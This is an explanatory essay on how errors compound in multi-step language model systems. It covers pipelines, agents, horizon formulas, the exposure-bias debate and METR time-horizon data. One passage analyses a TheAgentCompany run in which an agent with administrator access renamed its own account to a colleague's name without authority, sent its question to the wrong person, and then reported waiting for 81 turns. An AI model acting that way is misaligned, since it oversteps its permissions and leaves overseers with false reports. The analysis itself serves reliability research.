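# How small errors cascade in deployed language model systems

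## What an error cascade is

An error cascade is a chain in which one wrong step makes later steps wrong, even when those later steps are sound given what they received. Products that use a language model for real work usually call it many times on a single job. For example, one call summarises a document, the next drafts a plan from the summary, and a third writes the emails that the plan requires. If the summary gives a deadline as 15 May instead of the document's 15 March, the plan will schedule a reminder for May and the customer will get it two months late. Checking the plan against the summary, or the reminder against the plan, won't reveal the error, because each follows correctly from the text it was based on.

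A step is one unit of work in a longer task, such as a line of reasoning, a tool call or an edit. The context is the text the model can read when it produces its next output, including its own earlier outputs. Mistakes in the context are not marked as mistakes.

### How systems chain model calls

The simplest arrangement is a fixed pipeline, in which a programmer decides the order of the calls in advance and ordinary code pastes the output of one call into the prompt of the next. The system is easy to inspect because the model does not choose the next step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites Agentless, a fixed workflow for software engineering, as a sign that such simple control can be preferable. However, a pipeline cannot return to an earlier step unless the programmer wrote code for that.

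In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches for passages that match the user's question, places them in the context, and has the model answer from them. The search can return a passage that is wrong, out of date, or since withdrawn by its publisher. A model that faithfully summarises a withdrawn refund policy still gives the customer a wrong answer. The model can also answer wrongly when the search returns the right passage, because models sometimes fail to use information in the middle of a long prompt.

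An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. The harness is the software around the model that builds its context, calls its tools and decides when the run ends. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a test that shows unusually clearly how an agent's steps depend on one another. The agent answers about 33 requests in a row on the same data files, writing Python in a notebook that keeps every variable from one request to the next. In a task on Netflix's markets, the second request produces a list of candidate countries, the third reuses that list, and the twenty-fourth uses scores from the twelfth. On average, a request needs something from about 11 requests earlier. A variable with a wrong value stays in the notebook all that time without raising an error message.

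Teams of agents add handoffs, in which one agent, component or session passes a result to the next. In a common design, an orchestrator splits up the job and gives the pieces to agents that specialize in tasks such as browsing the web, writing code or reading files. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) describe how a handoff can lose work in *TheAgentCompany*, a benchmark that simulates a small software firm. In one team, the main agent sent browsing jobs to a dedicated browsing agent, which often ran out of steps. The main agent then delegated again with a revised plan, but the browsing agent often failed to pick up where it had stopped. This team completed 4.0% of the tasks, while a single agent running on the same model, GPT-4o, completed 8.6%. The team and the single agent also read web pages differently, so the gap does not isolate the effect of handoffs.

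Deployed products mix these arrangements. For example, an agent may use retrieval as one of its tools, and one stage of a pipeline may be an agent.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 article by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard definitions that engineers of conventional computer systems use to describe how errors spread. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. In the missed deadline example, the fault is whatever led the model to write the wrong month in the summary, the error is the wrong month itself, and the failure is the late reminder.

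Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never lead to failures. If no later step uses the date, the wrong month in the summary does no harm. Faults can also lie dormant until something activates them. An instruction that doesn't specify whether 03/05 means March or May does no damage until a document arrives with dates in that format. A service can also fail even though the system met its specification, because the specification described the job badly.

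In this scheme a system consists of components, and each component is itself a system. A wrong summary is therefore both a failure of the summarising component and an external fault for the component that plans from it. When this repeats from one component to the next, the result is a cascade in classical terms.

Conventional software can detect a damaged record with a checksum, a short number computed from the data that no longer matches once the data has changed. Such checks can't detect a false sentence written by a language model. Wang and colleagues describe this as a difference in the kind of state the system carries: an item in an agent's memory can be intact and still wrong, because its correctness depends on what it means and where it came from. Their example is a summary that turns "not checked" into "verified".

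Tracing a failed run requires distinguishing its origin from its symptom. The origin is the earliest wrong step whose consequences reach the final failure. The symptom is the point at which the failure becomes visible. Agents repair some of their early mistakes, and a repaired mistake is not an origin. Correcting the date in the late reminder fixes only the symptom. The summary still has the wrong month, and so will the next email drawn from it.

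### Accumulation, propagation and self-conditioning

People tend to use the term "compounding error" for several different ways that long jobs go wrong. For example, an agent might read two hundred receipts one after another and keep a running total in its context.

Suppose an agent reading two hundred receipts misreads receipt 12 and, for unrelated reasons, receipt 140. This is accumulation, where each further receipt makes at least one error more likely but the errors don't cause each other. The same would happen if two hundred people each read one receipt without communicating.

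Now suppose the agent misreads only receipt 12, taking $190 for $910. Every running total from there on is $720 too high, although the agent reads and adds every later receipt correctly. This is propagation, which is what "cascade" means in the strict sense. A scorer who marks each running total separately will count 189 errors and may conclude that the agent cannot add.

Self-conditioning is unusual because errors affect later steps that don't need the earlier results. An agent that gets a batch of early receipts wrong then misreads later ones more often than it would have with a clean record, even though it needs nothing from receipt 12 to read receipt 150. Evidence for this comes from an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, summarised by Wang and colleagues. When the experimenters gave a model the knowledge and plans it needed but put wrong earlier outputs into its history, its later accuracy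 fell.

The right fix depends on which kind of error has occurred. In the propagation case, one correction at receipt 12 repairs all 189 totals. Where separate slips have accumulated, the same correction repairs only one of them, so a more reliable reader or a check on every receipt is needed. Under self-conditioning, correcting the total may not be enough, because the bad readings are still in the context and the model reads them again before each new receipt.

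### The counterfactual test

A later mistake belongs to a cascade if the step would have been right given the right input. The running totals clearly meet this test. In messier work someone has to judge whether a mistake meets it, so Xu and colleagues included the test in the labelling rules of LongDS-Bench.

Under those rules, a wrong answer gets "Cascade Error" as its primary label only if the current request shows no obvious new mistake, the agent used a faulty earlier result, and correcting that result would probably make the answer right or close to right. For example, an agent that correctly ranks a set of candidates has produced a cascade error if the set was already wrong. If the right set exists but the agent uses an outdated one, the label is mismanaged state, because choosing the outdated set is a new mistake. If an agent inherits a bad number and also ignores an instruction in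 the current request, the new mistake is the primary label and the cascade is a contributing one, with a pointer to the request that produced the bad number.

Without the condition about new mistakes, the test would also count self-conditioning as a cascade, since cleaning up the context improves the later steps there too. But a self-conditioned step makes a new mistake, such as writing $400 when the receipt has $40, while a cascaded step handles its input correctly.

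A coding agent, Codex, applied the labels to 3,207 wrong answers, and cascades were the largest class among the errors specific to long sessions. Human annotators relabelled 200 cases without seeing Codex's labels and agreed with it on 81.5% of them, which is decent agreement for a taxonomy with so many similar categories. But both were judging from the record of the session, while the rule concerns what would have happened if the earlier result had been correct. A strict test would put the corrected result into the session and rerun the later step several times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs.

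Calling a failure a cascade means that the error began in an earlier step, but the later step may still be partly responsible for not catching it. A bookkeeper who receives a $910 receipt for a taxi across town should query it, and a designer may reasonably want an agent to do the same.

### The "Alex Turner" run, link by link

One failed run from TheAgentCompany has a chain of errors short enough to follow in full. The benchmark simulates a firm with its own code host, file store and chat system, and language models play the colleagues. Wang and colleagues reconstruct the run from its released trajectory, the full ordered record of the agent's messages, actions and observations, and use it as the running example in a study of 95 failed runs. Xu and colleagues, who built the benchmark, describe what is probably the same run, though they do not name Alex Turner and say the agent renamed "another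 user", while Wang and colleagues say it renamed its own account. The models tested on the benchmark, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind today's, so the run is useful as an example of how errors build on each other, not as a measure of what current agents do.

The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. Xu and colleagues report that it could not find Turner in the chat. It was logged in as an administrator, and instead of searching the directory, it opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner".

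The cascade began with that choice. A directory search might have prevented it. Tighter permissions might have too, since the task gave the agent no authority to write to the user directory, and an account without administrator rights would have had no administration page to open. A check right after the change could still have caught the error with little effort, because the new "Alex Turner" was the account the agent was using.

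Next the agent wrote its question, addressed it to Alex, and sent it to a different colleague. The counterfactual test gives a mixed result here. If the agent had found the real Alex, it would probably have written to the right person. But renaming its own account gave it no reason to write to somebody else, so under the LongDS-Bench rule the wrong recipient looks like a new mistake, not purely a consequence of the old one. Comparing the recipient's name with the name in the task before sending would have prevented it.

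From this point the chain is a cascade in the strict sense. The agent assumed its question had gone to Alex, so it made sense to wait for a reply, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting. Wang and colleagues note that two observations in the trajectory contained evidence of the error and that nothing in the run caught it. A verifier, meaning a program, model or person that checks a step or result before anything uses it, could have caught the error here. It would have had to check the sent message itself, not the agent's report of sending it.

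Even a true premise would not justify 81 turns of waiting. A harness rule that interrupts a run after, say, ten turns without new information would have prevented most of them, although it would not have revealed why no answer came. Self-conditioning may also have contributed, since each report of waiting was in the model's context when it wrote the next one. Separating that effect from the effect of the false premise would require deleting the earlier reports and running the agent again.

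The run ended after 98 agent actions and 22 minutes with nothing copied. Only two of those actions, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside the agent, and both came before the long wait began. The missing repository is the symptom a scorer sees. The renaming is a separate failure because the agent had no authority to do it, even if Alex had somehow replied and the server had started. Restarting the agent with its context from before the renaming would remove the false premise, but the chat system would still have an account called Alex Turner that does not belong to Alex Turner.

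## The arithmetic of chained steps

The Alex Turner run lasted 98 actions, and one bad choice was enough to make it fail. The chance that a long run avoids every such choice depends on the number of steps and the reliability of each. In the simplest model, every step has the same chance p of being right, and any wrong step makes the job fail. A job of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 100-step job succeeds about 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and about 90% if each is 99.9% reliable.

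The formula applies to both accumulation and cascades because it concerns only the first error. The value of pⁿ is the same whether that error spoils one receipt or 189 running totals.

### The horizon formula

If a system gets each step right with probability p, it completes a job of n steps with probability pⁿ. Its horizon, the longest job it can complete with a target success rate s, is therefore H = ln(s)/ln(p). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula on the assumptions that step accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. With s at 50%, the horizon is 69 steps for a system that is 99% accurate at each step and 693 steps for one that is 99.9% accurate.

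| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps | 1 step |
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 steps | 21 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 105 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 1,054 steps |

Small gains matter most when accuracy is already high because the horizon depends on the error rate. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is nearly −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the chance of an error. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy adds less than one percentage point, but it removes nine errors in ten and makes the horizon ten times as long. Adding the same 0.9 points to 80% accuracy would lengthen the horizon only from 3.1 steps to 3.3.

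Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that tests made of short questions can give a false impression of slowing progress. To double its horizon from 64 steps to 128, a system must raise its step accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5%. Doubling the horizon again, to 256 steps, raises the required accuracy only to 99.7%. A chart of step accuracy therefore flattens even while the length of job the system can finish keeps doubling.

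The same arithmetic supports a more pessimistic reading. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a forum post, quotes a commenter called Razied, who calls halving the error rate "a truly outstanding feat" and complains that it only doubles the length of a coherent text. Both readings are right about the formula but differ over how hard the next halving is, which the formula does not determine.

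The horizon also depends on the target success rate. At any step accuracy, the 90% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. A system with a 50% chance of finishing 693 steps can therefore do only about 10 steps if its owner accepts at most one failed job in a hundred.

### LeCun's argument

A language model writes autoregressively, producing each token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, including the tokens it has already produced. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that this dooms the approach. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) defines e as the probability that any one token leaves the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is pⁿ again with p = 1 − e. He concludes that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)."

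Even a short answer has hundreds of tokens, so a small chance of error per token, e, compounds quickly. If e is 1%, half of all answers have gone wrong by token 69, which is a few sentences in. For a 2,000-token answer to have an even chance of being correct, e would have to be about 0.035%.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but disputes the argument's assumptions that errors are independent, equally likely at every position, and never repaired.

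### Are errors independent and equally likely?

LeCun conceded that independence is a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, which Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. However, his formula does not require full independence. Let e be the hazard rate, here the chance that the next token is wrong given that every earlier token is right. If e is the same at every token, the ordinary rule for joint probabilities gives (1 − e)ⁿ as the chance that all n tokens are right. How often the model errs after its first mistake does not affect this chance, because the answer already contains an error. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) states the argument in this form.

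Dependence between errors matters when e is an average over many different jobs. Suppose half of a company's jobs are easy, with an error rate of 0.5% per step, and half are hard, with a rate of 1.5%. The average is 1%, and the simple formula predicts that 0.7% of 500-step jobs will succeed. About 4% will, nearly all of them easy ones, because the errors cluster in the hard jobs.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case against assuming that every token has the same error rate. It divides tokens into a few "key" ones, such as factual claims and logical operators, and a majority that syntax and the surrounding text almost determine. The probability of success is then roughly (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where k of the n tokens are key, e_key is their error rate, and e_non, the error rate of the rest, falls towards zero as context builds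 up. To estimate k, the paper cites Fang and colleagues, who found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context.

But unequal error rates alone don't make long answers more likely to succeed. If a 1,000-token answer has ten expected errors, its chance of success is 0.004% when the errors are spread evenly and about 0.003% when they are all concentrated in 90 key tokens. For small error rates, only the expected total matters. Arbuzov and colleagues' model avoids exponential decay only through its further hypothesis that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text.

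The chance that a long answer succeeds depends heavily on how the number of key tokens grows with length. If we ignore errors in other tokens, a 100-token answer with 10 key tokens, each wrong 2% of the time, succeeds 82% of the time. If key tokens stay at a tenth of the text, a 10,000-token answer has 1,000 of them and its chance of success is about two in a billion. If their number grows with the square root of length, there are 100 and the chance is 13%. With logarithmic growth there are 20 and the chance is 67%, and if the number stays at 10, the chance stays at 82%.

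The 9% figure is consistent with either case, since a fixed share of a longer text is still more tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues also infer a ceiling on the number of key tokens from a method that discards 99% of the context with little loss of accuracy, but the remaining 1% grows with the text too. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and that their decay curves are argued from supporting evidence, not fitted to data.

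*The Architecture of Errors* (2026), a sequel, adds that errors fall into a few recurring types. It reports that two exceptions, AssertionError and NameError, account for 86% of failures by 14 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because HumanEval checks answers with assertions. Almost any program that runs but computes the wrong thing therefore raises an AssertionError, whatever caused the mistake.

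Error rates can also rise during a run. Sinha and colleagues found that per-step accuracy fell as a run went on, partly because of self-conditioning. A constant error rate e fitted to the first few steps would then be too low for later ones.

### Adding repair

The weakest part of LeCun's argument is its assumption that errors are permanent. Arbuzov and colleagues credit this objection to the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who pointed to inner monologue, where a model reasons in writing before it answers. The model can write down a wrong answer, revise it, and finish with the right one. The chance of being wrong can therefore rise and then fall as the text gets longer, which (1 − e)ⁿ doesn't allow.

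A participant in the same forum discussion replied that a second claim survives this objection. If a model's predictions differ from real text by some average amount τ per token, a typical n-token passage from the model is about exp(−nτ) times as probable as a typical real passage. With τ at 0.01, it is about 22,000 times less probable after 1,000 tokens. The participant concluded that the model ends up in contexts its training data did not cover. The post's author answered that almost any comparison of long sequences yields such a factor, and that the useful question is whether each next step makes sense. I think the author's argument is stronger when the concern is whether the job gets done, because an email can be unlike any that a human would have sent and still give the right date.

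Sawtell-Rickson gave a Llama 3 model the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". On one attempt the model continued with "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook, but on others it left the error uncorrected. This shows that models can correct errors, but a handful of attempts can't establish how often they do.

Some theorists still assume from the outset that errors can't be repaired. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures the distance between a model's output and the right one, and assumes that adding tokens to both never brings them closer. This assumption fits actions that can't be undone, such as sending a message to the wrong colleague, but not a draft, where a later sentence can withdraw an earlier one.

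Miranda proposes a rival model in which a run is either on track or off track. At each step, a run that is on track goes off with probability e, and a run that is off track gets back on with probability r. Over time the two flows balance, so the share on track times e equals the share off track times r, which makes the share on track r/(e + r). With an error rate of 1% and a repair rate of 10%, that share is 0.10/0.11, or about 91%. If the two rates are equal, it is 50%. Without any repair it is zero, as in LeCun's formula.

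The 91% is the chance that a run is on track at a given step, not the chance that it has stayed on track throughout. After 100 steps, 63% of these runs have gone off track at least once, and each spell off track lasts 10 steps on average. That may be fine if only the final state matters, as with a running total. But if the agent sends emails as it goes, ten steps based on a false premise can do harm that a later correction won't undo.

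The chain also assumes that an old error is as easy to repair as a fresh one. With a repair rate r of 10%, the chance of going 81 turns without a repair, as the Alex Turner run did, would be about one in 5,000. A run chosen because it failed can't be used to estimate r, but it suggests that some errors are much harder for an agent to notice than others.

An alternative model assumes that only a fraction u of errors is fatal, and that the system repairs the others at once or they do no harm. If each step has error rate e, the chance of success over n steps is (1 − ue)ⁿ. With e at 1% and one error in ten fatal, the effective error rate is 0.1%. A 100-step task then succeeds about 90% of the time, and the 50% horizon, the length at which half of tasks succeed, is about 693 steps. If half of the errors are fatal, the horizon is about 138 steps. In this model, repairing nine errors in ten lengthens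 the horizon exactly as much as cutting the error rate to a tenth.

| Steps | No repair (e = 1%) | Two-state chain (r = 10%) | One error in ten fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 91% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 91% | 37% |
| 10,000 | about 0% | 91% | 0.005% |

The two repair models give nearly the same forecasts at 100 steps but completely different ones at 1,000, so testing an agent on jobs of only one length can't show which kind of repair it has. Miranda suggests fitting these curves to language models that work with a strict checker, such as software that verifies mathematical proofs, but the post includes no results.

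### The older theory from imitation learning

Robotics researchers encountered compounding errors in imitation learning well before the problem appeared in language models. In imitation learning, a program learns a task from records of an expert doing it. An expert driver stays near the middle of the road, so the records hardly show what to do at the edge. If the program drifts slightly, it reaches positions for which it has few examples, steers worse, and drifts further.

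Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on expected mistakes that grows with the square of the task's length. If a program imitating an expert errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, its chance of making a first mistake over T steps is at most about Tε. That mistake may lead to unfamiliar situations, where the program could err at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The expected number of mistakes can therefore be up to T²ε, compared with Tε if mistakes didn't affect later steps.

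Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems do get this bad, and give a formula from an example by Kääriäinen. With an error rate of 0.1% when the previous output is correct, the expected number of mistakes is about 4.7 instead of 0.1 over 100 steps, and about 284 instead of 1 over 1,000 steps. The formula is identical to the two-state chain with a repair rate equal to the error rate, so in effect the program recovers only by making a second error.

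Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects training examples while the program performs the task itself. The expert labels each situation the program reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The program then trains on all the examples collected so far, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, the examples include the situations that the program's mistakes lead to.

The extra cost is then at most about cTε, which grows in proportion to T. The term ε is the error rate in the situations that the program itself reaches, and c is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can steer the car back within a few steps, c is small, and DAgger can teach the program to recover in the same way. If the car has gone over a cliff, recovery is impossible, so c can be as large as T and the bound again grows with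 the square of T.

### Exposure bias

Training a language model to predict the next token is a form of imitation learning, with the writers of the training text as the experts. During training, the model always predicts the next token from the correct text so far, a method known as teacher forcing. In use, it predicts from text it has written itself, including any errors. The term "exposure bias" refers to both this mismatch and the compounding errors it can cause.

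Razied gives the example of a model that analyses a chess game and writes that the queen has been captured when it hasn't. Chess books don't contain that kind of mistake, so the model has few examples of how to correct it and continues as though the capture had happened. Razied cites DAgger and argues that fixing this would require a huge collection of models' mistakes with their corrections, perhaps many times larger than the internet. The post's author doubts that it would need to be so large, because learning to correct small deviations early would stop them from growing. Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own scored attempts, has since become a standard way to expose models to their own mistakes without anyone writing out the corrections.

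Foster, Block and Misra found in 2024 that even plain imitation doesn't have to get worse as sequences get longer. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates the result for language models. The result requires that one of the candidate models matches the expert exactly, and that training uses the logarithmic loss, the usual penalty for giving the true next token a low probability. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distance between the trained model's distribution over whole sequences and the expert's is at most 2 ln(M/δ)/N, where M is the number of candidate models and N is the number of training sequences.

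That bound doesn't depend on sequence length, provided that longer sequences don't require a larger family of models. If ln(M/δ) is 100 and N is 20,000, the squared distance is at most 0.01, so the model's average quality is within 0.1 of the expert's on a scale from 0 to 1. This is consistent with pⁿ because the bound limits the error over the whole sequence, so the error per token must be smaller when sequences are longer. The bound compares the model only with the expert, so a model that perfectly imitates error-prone writers will still make their errors.

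The guarantee fails when no model in the family matches the expert, which is realistic for a limited model trained on the whole internet. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the squared distance can then grow in proportion to length, even when the family contains a good model. If the best model has a squared distance of 0.0001, next-token training on sequences of 1,000 tokens can produce a model with a squared distance on the order of 0.1. They also prove that no training objective that adds up a loss for each token can avoid this growth in the worst case. Another method avoids it in principle but takes too much computation to be practical. These worst-case results show that length can hurt a model trained this way, but not how much it hurts any particular model.

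### Errors built in by training

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the debate over (1 − e)ⁿ overlooks a different kind of failure. The formula assumes that training has produced an accurate next-token predictor that occasionally makes errors during generation. If so, a program that checks the output and backtracks after each error could recover the right answer. But training can also leave a model unable to make one crucial choice, however much care is taken during generation.

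They demonstrate this with a simple puzzle. Several paths lead out from a central starting point, and only one reaches the goal. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, the start and the goal, and has to write out the right path. The only difficulty is choosing the first point after the start, which is easy when working backwards from the goal, and each later point follows from the one before.

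Teacher forcing keeps the model from finding this solution. During training, the model sees the correct earlier points, so it can predict every point after the first by looking up the next connection. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, only predicting the first point still requires looking ahead, and that turns out to be too little training signal for the model to learn how.

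Their models learned 200,000 training puzzles perfectly but did no better than chance on new puzzles of the same shape, which meant about 20% correct with five paths. When the experimenters supplied a random first point, the models almost always followed that path correctly to its end, except on puzzles with many paths, where training was difficult. When the experimenters had the models write the path in reverse, even small models trained from scratch learned the task. The models were small by current standards (the largest Transformer was GPT-2 Large) and answered without reasoning first, so the result shows one way training can fail but doesn't measure how often it fails in today's products.

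By the counterfactual test, these wrong paths are clean cascades, because one bad choice is followed by steps that are right given that choice. The constant-error formula describes them badly. Someone who saw 20% success on paths of four points and assumed the same error rate at every step would infer 67% accuracy per step and predict about 2% success on paths of ten points. Guessing among five paths would still succeed 20% of the time, because the extra points are easy.

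*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) connects this failure to exposure bias. The model gets the crucial token wrong because it never learned it in training, and then has to continue from its own mistake. Checking can still help, but it takes more attempts than it does for occasional slips. With five paths, a program that rejects wrong answers and tries again needs five attempts on average to find the right one. If a job has ten such choices in a row and only the final result can be checked, it needs nearly ten million.

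## What success rates on longer tasks show about compounding

One way to test these formulas is to give real agents tasks of different lengths and measure how quickly their success rate falls as length increases. The best-known data of this kind come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems.

### Task length in human time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from spotting the shell script in a list of four files (three seconds) to projects of up to 30 hours. Professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For 21 tasks they had only estimates. Each model then attempted each task about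 eight times, and the researchers scored each attempt as a success or a failure.

For each model they fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here, t is the human time and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1 and less if β is smaller.

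The agent's working time isn't part of the formula, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks the results, also explains that a task has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. So for a pile of separate receipts, the relevant figure is still the error rate per receipt.

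### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. This is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps. The success rate on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where the half-life h is the task length at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task. Ord took the model's good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

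In the half-life model, as in the step formula, the 50% horizon determines all the others, and the 80% horizon must be 0.32 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered that close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that, across models, the 50% horizons were 4 to 6 times as long as the 80% horizons, while the half-life model predicts 3.1 times. Real agents fail more often on short tasks than the model predicts, and less often on long ones.

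Part of that gap may come from errors in the human times. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that correcting for them might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and lengthen their 80% horizons by about 20%. A ratio of 5 would then fall to 2.9, slightly below Ord's prediction. But METR can't rule out corrections anywhere from 0 to 60% for the 50% horizon and from 0 to 50% for the 80% horizon, so the estimate doesn't settle whether the half-life model holds.

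The fit is much worse for people. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of twelve hours. A constant half-life of an hour and a half would put the twelve-hour rate at about 0.4%. Ord gives 6.25%, because he halves the rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it. He suggests that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the curve might mix people of different ability.

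### The case for a falling hazard

Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with the Weibull distribution, which is standard in survival analysis and lets the hazard change over time. The success rate is exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and κ determines whether the hazard rises or falls. When κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's half-life model. When κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. When κ is below 1, it falls, as it does for infants after their first weeks.

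Every model had a κ below 1. The best ones lay between 0.6 and 0.9, and people came out at about 0.37. These values largely restate METR's finding in another form, since an 80% horizon 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon corresponds to a κ between 0.82 and 0.63. The formula gives these success rates for three agents with the same 50% horizon:

| Task length | κ = 1 (half-life) | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
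|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

The results changed Ord's mind because κ was below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he writes that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He also noticed that κ stayed near 0.6 as models improved over the years. Progress had come from the scale parameter, which lowers the hazard at all times equally.

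Hamilton concludes that larger models make fewer errors but haven't acquired the human tendency to become less likely to fail as a task goes on. This is a little surprising, because transcripts show newer models recovering better from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues found that 12 of 31 failed runs by an early GPT-4 consisted of repeating actions that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 by o1, a later model. Hamilton warns against reading much into κ, since there is little data and METR's own curve fits it about equally well.

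If the hazard fell during a task, an agent that had got through the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second. Self-conditioning predicts the opposite. But METR scores a run only at its end, so these data don't record when anything went wrong. The one-hour and eight-hour points on the curve also come from different tasks.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

Suppose that at every task length, half of the tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard. Each task has a constant hazard, with a half-life of 8 hours for easy tasks and 30 minutes for hard ones.

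| Human time | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks, one run succeeds | All tasks, two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% | 58% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% | 45% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 36% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 50% | about 0% | 25% | 12.5% |

The average for single runs makes the hazard appear to fall, even though no task becomes safer. About 27% of runs fail in the first half hour, 20% of the remaining runs fail in the second, and 14% of those still left fail in the third. The failure rate drops because by 90 minutes most runs on hard tasks have failed, and 88% of the surviving runs are on easy ones. The 50% horizon for the mixture is 91 minutes and the 80% horizon is 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.5, which is within METR's range.

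Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, some mixture of constant-hazard tasks reproduces METR's curve exactly. Mixtures of tasks with rising hazards can reproduce it too. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard, varied the difficulty between tasks, and got a fitted κ of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's figures for the best models. More data of the same kind couldn't distinguish a mixture from a falling hazard, because both predict the same success rate at every task length.

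Success rates vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and gets mixed results on the rest. Differences between fields are even larger. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) puts time horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software, partly because the models' vision is poor.

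OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work and 35% of those needing four to eight. If the risk of failure were constant for each hour of work, success on the longer tasks would be about 21%, because doubling the length squares the success rate. But success also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. This mixture could explain the smaller decline even if the agents didn't become less likely to fail as they worked.

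### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs of the same task can show how much tasks of a given length differ in difficulty, which the average curve cannot. If they differ a lot, two runs of one task will tend to succeed or fail together. If they are all equally hard, the two results will agree only as often as expected by chance.

In the table of easy and hard tasks, the chance that two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed is 45%, which equals the chance that a single run of a two-hour task succeeds. The two chances match in every row, and would match for any mix of easy and hard tasks, because running a constant-hazard task twice exposes the agent to the same total risk as one run at double the length.

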